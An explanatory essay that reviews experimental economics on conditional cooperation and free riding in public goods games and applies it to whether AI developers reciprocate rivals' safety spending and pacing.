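# Laboratory evidence on conditional cooperation and what it implies for reciprocity in AI safety

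## What is conditional cooperation, and what is the question about AI developers?

Conditional cooperation is the willingness to contribute to a shared benefit provided that others do too. For example, a neighbour might help clear a common path only when the rest of the street helps. Economists and psychologists study this behaviour mostly in the laboratory, with modest sums of real money, because they can control exactly what cooperation costs and who gains from it. They usually use an experiment called the public goods game.

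This behaviour has recently become of practical interest in artificial intelligence. A company that spends money and time making its AI systems safe has less of both for competing with other companies, and it would like to know how those companies will respond.

### The public goods game

A public good, in economics, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can shut anyone out. Clean air is the stock example. In the game a pot of money stands in for it. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put in the pot. The experimenter then multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Player i earns

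payoff_i = E − g_i + m × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n)

Here E is the endowment of tokens, g_i is the player's own contribution, n is the number of players and m is the marginal per capita return, which is what each player gets back from one token in the pot. The game is a dilemma when m is below 1 and n × m is above 1. A player then earns more by keeping a token than by contributing it, but the group gains from every token contributed.

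Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, and Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same numbers. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four players, including the one who gave it, or 1.6 in total. If all four players give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 20. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The fourth player also keeps the original 20 tokens, for a total of 44.

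The table gives one player's earnings for every case in which the others contribute either all or nothing.

| Others who give all 20 tokens | Earnings from giving 20 | Earnings from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more by keeping the tokens, because each token given costs 1 and brings back only 0.4. A player who cares only about his or her own earnings therefore gives nothing and does not need to guess what the others will do. Four such players earn 20 each, when they could have earned 32. Fischbacher and Gächter call this a "socially inefficient outcome", since the group loses more than a third of its possible income.

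In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The public goods game extends this structure to larger groups and to degrees of cooperation. The degrees matter here because they let a person answer a contribution of ten tokens with ten, six, or none.

Knowing the others' choices in advance does not give a selfish player a reason to cooperate either. In Fischbacher and colleagues' design, one member of each group can choose a contribution based on the average of the other three. If that member is selfish, the best contribution is still zero, because it cannot change what the others have already chosen.

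### Conditional cooperators and free riders

A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more, while a free rider contributes nothing whatever the others do. A single contribution cannot show how a player would respond to different contributions by others. Someone who gives ten tokens might always give ten, or might be a conditional cooperator who expects everyone else to give ten. If that conditional cooperator expected the others to give nothing, they might also give nothing and look exactly like a free rider. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore used the strategy method, asking each player in advance how much they would contribute at every possible average contribution by the others. They then classified players by the resulting schedules.

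Conditional cooperators can give less than others do, as long as they give more when others give more. A player who gives six when the others average ten, and three when they average five, meets the definition. This pattern is called imperfect matching.

The definition also does not specify a motive. Fischbacher and colleagues list several candidates, including a dislike of unequal earnings and a wish to repay kindness. They had their subjects play only once, and told them so, to exclude the hope that a contribution will bring a later reward from the same people. Outside the laboratory that hope is nearly always present, and it can produce the same behaviour as a real preference for returning cooperation.

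### Two kinds of reciprocity

Preference-based reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation even when doing so brings no future gain. Strategic reciprocity means doing so because it brings gains over repeated dealings. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls the first kind intrinsic and the second instrumental. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, describe intrinsic reciprocity as backward-looking, because it responds to what the other person did, and instrumental reciprocity as forward-looking, because it depends on what the other person may do next.

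Sobel illustrates the difference with a story about injury, though the same reasoning applies to favours. Paul, an executive for more than ten years, loses his job when business turns bad and destroys company documents as he leaves. If he wants to show future employers that he can't be pushed around, he should be less likely to do this the closer he is to retirement, and he has a reason to let people know he did it. If he only wants to repay what he regards as an injustice, his age should make no difference and he gains nothing from publicity. His decision should depend instead on how his employer treated him beforehand and whether she had any choice about dismissing him.

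The end of a relationship is therefore the natural place to tell the two motives apart. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2011) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other and can choose differently for the last round. A player they call a strong reciprocator copies the first mover's choice in every round, while a reputation builder copies it until the last round and then defects. Before the last round both behave the same way, so an observer cannot tell them apart even after a long record of mutual cooperation.

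Higher stakes can also separate them, depending on which payoffs rise. Suppose selfish players all contribute until somebody defects, then stop for good. Reuben and Suetens give the condition under which such players can sustain cooperation: the probability of another round must be at least (T − C) / (T − D), where T is what a lone defector earns, C what each player earns when all cooperate and D what each earns when all defect. With the payoffs of the 20-token game, this is (44 − 32) / (44 − 20), or one half. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the required probability unchanged, but raising only the lone defector's payoff from 44 to 68 increases it to three quarters. Strategic reciprocity thus becomes harder to sustain as the gain from defecting alone grows relative to the gain from mutual cooperation.

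Preference-based reciprocity has no such threshold. It may also weaken as it requires more sacrifice, since a person can value repaying a kindness and still find the sacrifice too great. But expecting little future interaction is no reason for it to stop.

Strategic cooperation can depend on believing that other people cooperate for non-strategic reasons. Reuben and Suetens explain that a purely selfish player may cooperate in the early rounds because she believes that enough of her possible partners are true reciprocators, whose goodwill is worth keeping.

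### Safety effort as a contribution

Safety effort here means a developer spending money or time, or giving up some of its lead over competitors, to lower the risk from its AI systems. It includes testing a model before release, researching how to control it, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. The companies in question are frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level.

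Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue for treating work on AI safety as a contribution to a public good. A company bears the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to rely on other companies' efforts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues that companies have too little incentive to prevent many of the harms from AI because those harms fall on third parties. It adds that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and that governments face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

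The game fits AI safety only partly, because some safety work pays for itself. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot misinforms customers about cancellation terms. The agency's reputation suffers, so it has a selfish reason to train the chatbot better or to pay the underlying model's supplier to do so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes in a footnote that, up to a point, a safer product is a better one and can earn more, whereas preventing harm to outsiders brings no such reward. Other safety work has benefits that everyone can share. Any developer can adopt published methods, testing tools and incident-handling procedures without leaving less for the rest, and all gain from a lower chance of a catastrophe that would strike everybody. Much safety work falls between these two kinds. In Tsoy's model,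 which covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, the supplier's safety training helps all its client firms at once, but their fees return only part of the benefit to the supplier. Blomquist and colleagues point out that specialist staff and computing power are as scarce in safety work as elsewhere, and that some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives companies and states a motive to keep them private.

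This division affects what counts as evidence of reciprocity. If two developers both cut their chatbots' error rates in the same year, they may be responding to the same customers, without either having noticed what the other did. Reciprocity is a plausible explanation only when a developer loses more from the effort than it gains.

Pacing is the clearest case of a contribution that requires sacrifice, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two interests that affect a company's choice of speed. The first is avoiding a shared danger. In the model, a catastrophe that starts at any company destroys the stakes of all of them, but each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, which is one third when three equal companies compete. (In the 20-token game, the contributor's share is one quarter, or 0.4 out of 1.6.) A company's share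 would be even smaller if the model counted losses to people outside the industry. The second interest is winning a commercial prize, which is more likely for a company that arrives earlier. The shared danger resembles the pot in the public goods game, but the prize has no counterpart there because nobody earns anything for finishing ahead of the others.

### The question about rivals

In July 2026, Axios applied the prisoner's dilemma, a game used in laboratory studies of cooperation, to AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That September, its article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who doubted that they could safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments or rivals to help impose restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, selfish players who meet only once both defect.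 AI companies, however, meet repeatedly and watch one another, and the people who run them may not be selfish in the sense that the theory requires.

The empirical question is how AI developers will respond when they see a rival make a safety effort. They could increase their own effort, leave it unchanged, or take advantage of the rival's effort to get ahead.

The first response is conditional cooperation. The second is what a free rider would do, and also what a company would do if it had set its safety budget on other grounds. The third, cutting back, does not arise for a selfish player in the linear game. Keeping 20 tokens gains that player 12 whether the others give everything or nothing, so their contributions don't make free riding more tempting. Competition between developers may be different, since a rival's three-month pause could be worth a great deal to the company just behind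 it. A developer might also cut back for the more innocent reason that another has already published a good test for dangerous behaviour, which leaves it with less need to build its own.

The size of the response matters as much as its direction. Suppose the players in the 20-token game could see a contribution and add to their own before the experimenter shares out the pot. A first mover who puts in one token gets back 0.4 if nobody reacts. If each of the other three adds half a token in reply, the pot grows by 2.5 tokens and the first mover gets back exactly 1, breaking even. Even a selfish player would gain by going first if the others added more than this, but if they added less, the first mover would lose out even though they had reciprocated.

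Developers can reciprocate a rival's safety effort only if they can observe it. Laboratory subjects learn contributions as exact numbers. Developers know what safety problems arose in their own training runs and how their models did on internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they keep much of this information to themselves. A competitor may see that a release is late without knowing whether safety testing or an ordinary engineering fault delayed it, and only a delay for safety testing is a contribution to reciprocate.

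## How many people match what others contribute?

In most laboratory samples, between half and three quarters of subjects are conditional cooperators, and between a tenth and a third are free riders. Economists have found shares in this range many times since 2001. They still disagree about why subjects cooperate conditionally, because many behave in much the same way when their partners are computers, which gain nothing from a contribution.

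### The original experiment

Fischbacher and colleagues divided 44 University of Zurich students into eleven groups of four. The students were in their first two semesters, and none studied economics. The researchers explained the 20-token game, in which each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every group member, and asked ten questions about it. All 44 students answered every question correctly.

Each student then made two decisions without knowing what the others had chosen. One was an unconditional contribution of 0 to 20 tokens. The other was the schedule used in the strategy method, a table in which the student entered how many tokens they would contribute for each of the 21 possible values of the other three members' average contribution, rounded to a whole number.

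The experimenters made both decisions count for money so that participants had a reason to answer seriously. When everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member's contribution came from the table, and the other three members' contributions came from their single numbers. Nobody knew beforehand whom the die would pick, so any entry could affect what participants earned.

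Fischbacher and colleagues give an example in which the four members choose 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens as their single numbers, and the die picks the member who chose 10. The other three average 6. She entered 5 beside 6 in her table, so she contributes 5. The pot holds 23 tokens, and each member receives 9.2. With the 15 tokens she kept, she earns 24.2. If she had entered 0, she would have earned 27.2, so her partial matching cost her 3 tokens.

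| Pattern in the table | Students | Share | Average single number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 | 50% | 8.4 |
| Free rider | 13 | 30% | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | 14% | 9.0 |
| Other | 3 | 7% | 12.7 |

The students with hump-shaped contribution patterns matched the others closely up to about ten tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly at every entry. The rest mostly gave somewhat less than the others, and only 11.9 percent of the entries in the 22 tables were above the others' average.

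The average of 2.0 tokens that the free riders gave as their single number is harder to understand. A selfish student might give something in the hope that the member picked by the die would match it, as Fischbacher and colleagues note in a footnote, but doing so would usually lose money. One extra token raises the average of three people by a third of a token, so even an exact matcher would typically add only a third, and the giver would get back 0.4 × 1⅓, or about 0.53 of a token. Some of these students had probably misjudged the game, although they had passed the test on it.

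### Replications and wider populations

In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) collected data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Researchers had not always sorted subjects by the same criteria, so Thöni and Volk wrote tighter ones. Under their rules, a conditional cooperator's entries either never fall and rise at least once as the others' average rises, or have a correlation of at least 0.5 with that average. An unconditional cooperator enters the same positive amount whatever the others' average is. The entries of "triangle" cooperators, their name for the hump-shaped type, rise to a peak and then fall as the others' average rises.

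The Zurich result held up well under these definitions. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and unconditional cooperation was very rare. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) report in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* that the average share of conditional cooperators in the review was 62 percent. The share of free riders was less steady, at 30 percent in the Zurich sample but 23 and 15 percent in two later samples that Fischbacher and co-authors collected with the same method.

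People who share a label also vary a lot. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, report that 551 subjects filled in 397 different tables, 381 of which only one person chose. The only tables shared by more than a handful of people were giving nothing throughout and matching exactly throughout. Fallucchi and colleagues therefore assign each subject to the nearest of five simple rules, including giving nothing, giving half of what the others give and giving the same as the others. By this method, 27 percent of the original 44 students are strong matchers, close to one for one, and 20 percent are weak matchers, close to one for two. Another 43 percent are closest to giving nothing, though only 30 percent actually gave nothing. A headline figure of one half or more so includes people who match only weakly.

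The average strength of matching is about one half. In experiments described below, students in Prague and Munich raised their own contribution by about 0.5 tokens for each token that the others' average rose. This response is too weak for a first mover in the 20-token game to recover the cost of one extra token, which would require each of the other three players to add half a token. The extra token raises the average that each of them responds to by only a third of a token, so each adds a sixth of a token and the first mover gets back 0.6. If the three also kept responding to one another, each would end up adding a quarter of a token and the first mover would get back 0.7, still a loss.

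Students are a narrow group to generalise from. In *Who Cooperates?*, Bechtel and Scheve (2017) included a public goods game in representative surveys of 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Almost half the population used a conditionally cooperative strategy, and these people were on average richer, younger and better educated than the rest.

People who expect others to give a lot tend to give a lot themselves, but the expectation may not be the cause, since generous people may assume that others are generous too. Bechtel and Scheve's surveys therefore included an experiment that varied what respondents expected of others. Respondents led to expect more cooperation contributed significantly more, so expectations do affect contributions. In an earlier version of the paper, *Public Goods, Reciprocity, and the Causal Effect of Expected Cooperation*, this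 effect was strongest among people whose tables showed positive reciprocity. But people who wrongly believe that contributing is profitable when others contribute would also give more when they expected more cooperation.

### Whether the same people keep matching

If matching reflects a settled attitude, a person who matches in one game should match in others. Eichenseer and Moser (2020), in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games*, compared a public goods game with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other. Subjects who returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also matched others' contributions more in the public goods game. The prisoner's dilemma identified selfish subjects less well.

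Evidence on whether people keep the same strategy over time is mixed. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, review several studies that measured the same people repeatedly. Volk and colleagues measured their subjects three times in five months, and half chose the same strategy each time, most often conditional cooperation. Muller and colleagues measured theirs five times, and only 37 percent never changed strategy. Brosig and colleagues found that conditional cooperation declined when the same subjects came back.

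Gächter and colleagues then varied the payoffs by having 138 United States residents, recruited online, play eight versions of the prisoner's dilemma without learning the results in between. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 500 points. A second mover who defected against a cooperator earned 600 points in some versions and 800 in others, and left the first mover with between 20 and 180 points. Only 13 percent of the subjects were conditional cooperators in all eight versions. Another 13 percent defected every time, and the remaining 74 percent changed strategy at least once. Subjects returned cooperation more often when defecting would hurt the first mover more, and less often when it would earn them more.

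So most people who match seem to weigh what matching costs them against how much it helps the other person, rather than follow a fixed principle of repaying cooperation. How someone is classified in one game may therefore not predict what they do when the stakes change. Gächter and colleagues infer that leading by example may achieve little where defecting pays well, which gives reason to doubt that a company in a commercial race will follow a cautious rival.

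This sensitivity is hard to reconcile with the pooled public goods data, because Thöni and Volk found similar shares of conditional cooperators under quite different returns and group sizes. One possible reason is that some subjects in public goods games do not understand the payoffs well enough to respond to them.

### Matching with computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West tested this suspicion in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) by having people play with computers. Contributing a token still costs the player 0.6 on balance but benefits no other person, so a subject who wants to be fair to others or repay them has no reason to contribute. Yet the subjects divided into the same types as they do with human partners. Those who misunderstood the game cooperated more, and the standard control questions did not ensure that subjects understood it.

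This experiment had only 40 subjects, and an earlier one with computers had 72, so Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin repeated the comparison with 845 people in Lausanne, who each filled in one table for human partners and another for computers. The instructions said that each computer would contribute a random amount, and subjects had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were grouped only with computers.

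With human partners, 76 percent of subjects were conditional cooperators and 10 percent were free riders. With computers, 69 percent were conditional cooperators and 17 percent were free riders. On average, subjects contributed 89 percent as much to groups of computers as to groups of people. Only 7 percent matched people and gave nothing to computers, as a clear-headed conditional cooperator should. Another 65 percent matched both.

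Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin suggest that many of these people mistake the game for one in which contributing pays only if others contribute too, as it would if the group had to reach a target together. In such a game, even an entirely selfish player would sensibly look at what the others give. The table may also encourage people to vary their answers, since it has 21 boxes with a different average beside each. For some subjects, the experimenters filled in every box with 20 beforehand. Subjects were free to change the numbers, but only one of these 64 people changed them all to zero when playing with computers. When the boxes started at zero, 58 percent still replaced the zeros with a matching pattern.

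However, the 7 percent figure counts only people who entered zero in all 21 boxes for the computers. It excludes anyone who matches people mainly out of fairness but is unsure about the game and gives the computers a few tokens as well. The 65 percent who matched both may include many such people, so 7 percent is better read as a lower bound on the share of subjects who match for social reasons.

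A computer may also not be a neutral partner. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, subjects playing a prisoner's dilemma treated a computer much as they treated a human opponent, but they defected 16 percent more often against a roulette wheel than against a human. The researchers think people credited the computer, but not the wheel, with the ability to learn from their earlier choices. However, these subjects were not told how the computer worked. This objection is weaker for the larger Lausanne experiment, where subjects knew that the computer chose at random, much as a roulette wheel does.

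Another reply is that cooperation is a habit, learned among people and carried over to machines. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin accept that this is possible but point out that it doesn't support the usual interpretation. If habit can make people cooperate with a computer, it can also make them cooperate in a single anonymous encounter with a stranger, in which case the strangers' game doesn't reveal a considered preference either. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) describes a related experiment that asked participants directly about their motives. More than half said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

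### Attempts to remove the confusion

If confusion causes matching, better explanations should reduce it. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required subjects to answer ten control questions correctly before continuing. They then asked which contribution would maximise a player's own benefit if the others had contributed 30 units. Only 2.5 percent of subjects in one experiment and 4 percent in another misunderstood. Wang and colleagues concluded that contributions made with human partners express social preferences, and suggested that social norms might explain those made with computers.

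Two groups of critics replied within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed to a question that Wang and colleagues had taken from the 2016 experiment. Subjects were asked whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but 74 percent of the subjects in Wang and colleagues' second experiment got this wrong, even after passing the quiz. These critics also cite a sample of 2,042 people in which about 40 percent failed a question much like the one that Wang and colleagues relied on.

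The question about dependence seems the more relevant of the two. A subject can learn from a quiz that the answer is zero when the others give 30, and still believe that the answer generally depends on what the others give. That belief would lead the subject to match the others' contributions in the table, even without any wish to reciprocate.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, point out that Wang and colleagues credited their ten questions with the low level of confusion but had no comparison group that received fewer questions and less feedback. The subjects in Wang and colleagues' study also kept contributing substantially to computers. Fosgaard and Wengström add that measured confusion depends on whether the experimenter describes the game as giving to a common pot or taking from it.

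Wang and colleagues answered both letters. They argue that confusion "should be minimized rather than used to explain cooperation", a phrase from the title of a reply to Strømland and colleagues. In *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, Shen, He and colleagues (2024) object to treating prosocial preference and confusion as the only two options.

Experimenters in Munich told 45 students that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and explained why. Another 48 students received the standard instructions. The students played in groups of three, with a return of 0.5 per token. Among those told the best selfish strategy, 67 percent were conditional cooperators and 18 percent were free riders, compared with 60 and 13 percent of those given the standard instructions. Neither difference was statistically significant.

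This is good evidence that many people keep matching what others contribute after someone has shown them how to earn more. But some of the informed students may have read the extra paragraph without understanding it, since they did not do significantly better on the control questions (81 percent of answers correct, against 75 percent). The samples were also small enough to miss a moderate effect.

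Fallucchi and colleagues tested understanding through players' choices. They gave 148 participants at the University of East Anglia the usual game and three variants in which a selfish player should contribute something. In one variant, the first tokens a player keeps are worth a lot and later ones less and less, so the best selfish contribution is always 7 tokens out of 20. If the others give 3 each, a player who blindly copies them earns £16.19. Giving 7 would earn that player £16.67 and each of the others £1.60 more, so copying a low contribution in this game leaves everyone worse off.

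Most of the strong matchers avoided this mistake. When the others gave little, the strong matchers gave the amount that was best for themselves, and when the others gave more than that, they matched at or near one for one. Only four of the 148 participants systematically made choices in all three variants that left everyone worse off, and two of those four were strong matchers. People who followed a crude rule or did not understand the payoffs would not have switched to matching at the right point.

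According to Fallucchi and colleagues, a norm against giving less than others best explains why people match contributions. In their model, a player loses ρ × (shortfall)² in satisfaction for contributing less than the others' average, and nothing for contributing more. In the ordinary game, holding back one token gains 0.6, so a player with ρ above about 0.6 matches exactly. Dislike of inequality fits the choices less well. It would have to be extremely strong to produce one-for-one matching, and even then it would make people match low contributions too.

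These results are evidence that some of the measured matching is real. Strong matchers made up 27 percent of the participants. Weak matchers, another 22 percent, were hard to tell apart from selfish players in two of the three variants, so their matching in the ordinary game may be a poor guide to how they would behave elsewhere. Fallucchi and colleagues also labelled every token on the screen with what it would pay and to whom, which may have helped people who would have found the original design confusing. Only 6 percent of their free riders set their single number above zero, compared with 22 percent in three experiments that used the older display.

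### Separating the causes

Even a person who understands the game perfectly may match for several reasons. She may want to repay the others for what they chose to do, which is reciprocity in the narrow sense. She may want to do what people generally do, or she may dislike ending up richer than the others. In 2018, experimenters in Prague tried to measure each of these motives. They had 191 students fill in four versions of the table, in varying order. The students were in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a return of 0.75.

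In the standard version, the other members chose their own contributions. Another version differed only in that their contributions were copied from the choices of three people outside the group. The other members deserved no credit for these contributions, so a wish to repay them could not matter. In a further version, a computer drew the contributions at random, which left no human behaviour to imitate. The last version replaced the others' average contribution with an average of random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution. A higher number no longer meant that the others had given more, so even a dislike of inequality gave no reason to respond to it.

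If the causes simply add up, the drop in matching from each version to the next measures the cause that the experimenters removed.

| What the number in the table stood for | Tokens added per one-token rise | Cause removed at this step | Its share of standard matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other members' own choices | 0.495 | | |
| Choices copied from outsiders | 0.492 | Reciprocity | Under 1% |
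| Contributions drawn by a computer | 0.440 | Conformity | About 10% |
| Unrelated random numbers | 0.322 | Dislike of inequality | About 24% |

The remaining 65 percent or so is matching to a meaningless number. The experimenters attribute it mostly to confusion and anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant figure to pull one's answer towards it.

The researchers worried that students who had filled in several similar tables might have missed the difference between them, so they reran the standard version and the version with the meaningless number, using separate groups of 60, clearer instructions and a quiz. The meaningless number now accounted for 59 percent of the matching, and for 45 percent among students who answered every question on the conditional task correctly. The shares of conditional cooperators moved in the same direction.

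| Subjects | Match people | Match computers or meaningless numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Lausanne, 845 people | 76% | 69% |
| Prague, 191 students | 58% | 41% |
| Prague, second experiment | 62% | 33% |
| Prague, second experiment, perfect quiz only | 69% | 29% |

Subjects who understand the game better seem to match other people's contributions slightly more, and meaningless numbers less. The last row is only suggestive, because the students with perfect answers were self-selected and their differences from the full groups were not statistically significant. It is still consistent with Fallucchi and colleagues' finding that some subjects are confused by the game, while others understand it and match anyway.

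The tiny figure for reciprocity may be too low. A student who wanted to repay kindness to people in general, not just to members of her own group, would still have matched the outsiders' choices, and the Prague method counts this as conformity. When the experimenters looked only at students who had matched in the standard version, reciprocity rose to 8 percent, although they warn that selecting people this way exaggerates it. Earlier studies disagree about how much reciprocity matters. Bardsley and Sausgruber credited it with two thirds of the combined effect of reciprocity and conformity. But in their design, group members saw what another group gave before choosing for themselves, which probably made conformity look weaker than it was. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner found only a small role for reciprocity, with anchoring and dislike of inequality explaining most of the matching.

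### How much of the matching is reciprocity

Researchers often use the strength of matching to measure reciprocity without making these distinctions. *The determinants of trust*, which uses representative samples from six OECD countries, does this explicitly, on the grounds that the two are conceptually close. The Prague results suggest that this measure can overstate reciprocity severalfold.

The answer depends on how broadly one defines reciprocity. If it means any socially motivated matching by people who expect nothing in return, it includes conformity and dislike of inequality. In the Prague experiments, reciprocity in this sense accounts for 35 to 55 percent of the matching that the table measures, with the higher figure coming from the students who understood the task best. If that range is applied to the 62 percent of subjects whom the pooled studies class as conditional cooperators,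 roughly a fifth to a third of all subjects would match for social reasons. This estimate is rough because the percentages describe the strength of matching and not the number of people who match, but it is not far from the 27 percent whom Fallucchi and colleagues class as strong matchers.

The motive for matching others matters outside the laboratory. A developer that wanted to repay a rival would respond to a pause the rival chose, but not to one a court imposed. A developer that disliked unequal burdens might respond to both, and one that followed industry norms would look at what most companies were doing. The best available estimate is that the narrow motive of repaying particular partners for a choice they made accounts for less than 1 percent of the measured matching. The figure that is probably too high is 8 percent.

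## Why do contributions fall when the game is repeated?

In a public goods game of ten rounds, players typically give about half their tokens in the first round and between 10 and 30 percent in the last. Conditional cooperation can produce this fall even in a group without free riders, because most people give a little less than they expect others to give. Players also learn from their own earnings that giving costs them money, and some stop giving when they know the game is about to end. Economists disagree about how much of the fall each cause explains.

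*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) provides the most complete record of the fall, covering 237 games with 17,940 participants. On average, players contributed 49 percent of their tokens in the first round and 2.4 percentage points less in each later round. At that rate, contributions would fall to about 27 percent by the last round of a ten-round game.

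Contributions fall much faster in some groups. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, put players in groups of five and gave each player 50 tokens, with a return of 0.5 per token contributed. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 24.1 tokens per player to 5.8 in groups that stayed together, and from 25.4 to 12.2 in groups that a computer reshuffled after every round. In the last round, nine of the 30 players in fixed groups still contributed, giving 19.4 tokens on average.

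### Imperfect matching

Fischbacher and Gächter tried to trace the fall to individual preferences. Each of their 140 students filled in the usual table of contributions and also played ten rounds of the 20-token game, in groups that changed every round. Before learning each round's result, the students guessed the average contribution of the other three members of their group, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. The entry for that guess in a student's table gives a prediction of what the student will contribute in that round.

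Contributions fell in all six sessions, from about 8 tokens to about 2, and the students nearly always gave less than they expected from others. Their expectations followed a simple rule:

expectation now = 0.118 + 0.415 × (others' average last round) + 0.569 × (own expectation last round)

The two weights add up to almost 1, so expectations follow others' contributions with a delay and barely fall on their own. If everyone gave exactly what they expected others to give, this rule would lower contributions by at most 14 percent over the whole game.

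Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the game, starting from the students' real first-round choices and changing one assumption at a time.

| How simulated players contribute | How they form expectations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match exactly | Copy the last round | Stays at 8 tokens |
| Match exactly | Adjust gradually, as the students did | Stays near 8 tokens |
| Follow the students' tables | Copy the last round | Falls faster than the real contributions |
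| Follow the students' tables | Adjust gradually | Follows the real contributions closely |
| All follow one average table | Adjust gradually | Similar, but levels off near the end |

Contributions fall only in the simulations where players match others' contributions imperfectly. They fall even in the last row, where all players are identical, so the fall doesn't require differences between people. The average contribution table is close to the line 0.956 + 0.425 × (others' average). If every player follows this line and expects others to contribute what they did in the last round, contributions drop from 8 to 4.4, 2.8 and then 2.1, and settle near 1.7.

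Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders only speed up the decline. The average table includes the zeros of the free riders, who were 23 percent of the sample. Without them, the line becomes about 1.24 + 0.55 × (others' average), and contributions still fall from 8 to about 2.8 by the tenth round. The conclusion therefore holds, although free riders do lower the final level.

The students' contributions fell more slowly than the average table implies, partly because expectations take time to adjust. They also gave more in the actual rounds than their tables predicted, especially early on. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some were trying to keep overall cooperation high, even though their partners kept changing.

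The simulation produces the same fall in contributions whatever makes people match what others give, whether confusion or a wish to be fair. The Prague and Lausanne experiments suggest that much of the matching in the tables is confusion.

### A worked example

Suppose three conditional cooperators each give 90 percent of the average they saw from the other three players in the last round, while a fourth player gives nothing. The cooperators start by giving 12 tokens each. Each of them sees contributions of 12, 12 and 0, which average 8, and so gives 7.2 in the next round. They then see 7.2, 7.2 and 0, which average 4.8, so each gives about 4.3. Each round multiplies a cooperator's contribution by 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6.

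With four such cooperators and no free rider, each sees an average of 12 and gives 10.8, then 9.7. The multiplier is now 0.9. In general it is

k × (n − 1 − f) / (n − 1)

where k is the fraction of the others' average that a cooperator gives, n is the size of the group and f is the number of free riders. Precision of matching enters through k and group composition through f, and either can cause a collapse without the other.

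| Group of four | Multiplier | Cooperator's contribution, rounds 1 to 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four exact matchers | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 |
| Four who give 90% | 0.9 | 12, 10.8, 9.7, 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Three exact matchers, one free rider | 0.67 | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Three who give 90%, one free rider | 0.6 | 12, 7.2, 4.3, 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Four who give 50% | 0.5 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Almost 0 |

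Removing the free rider does little for a group whose members match only half of what they see others contribute. Even without a free rider, such a group does worse than a group of three exact matchers and one free rider. But exact matching preserves cooperation only if everyone does it.

These players react fully to the last round, which real subjects do not. If the cooperators adjusted their expectations about as slowly as Fischbacher and Gächter's students, they would put a weight of 0.42 on what they saw and 0.58 on what they had expected (both rounded). The multiplier would then rise from 0.6 to about 0.83 with the free rider, and from 0.9 to about 0.96 without. After ten rounds, the cooperators would still be giving 2.3 tokens with the free rider and 8.2 without.

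### Learning that giving costs money

A rival explanation is that many players begin with a wrong or vague idea of the game and discover by trial and error that they earn more by giving less. Burton-Chellew and West reason that this is easier when a player's own choice has a larger effect on his or her earnings. They measure that effect as the share of the possible range of earnings that the player controls:

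(1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m × (n − 1))

Here m is the return per token. In the 20-token game the share is 0.6 / 1.8, or one third. The rest depends on the other players, whose changing contributions can hide the cost of a player's own. The share is larger when groups are small or returns are low, so players should learn faster in those games. Across the 237 games, contributions did fall faster in both cases. They also tended to fall faster when players could see what the others in their group earned.

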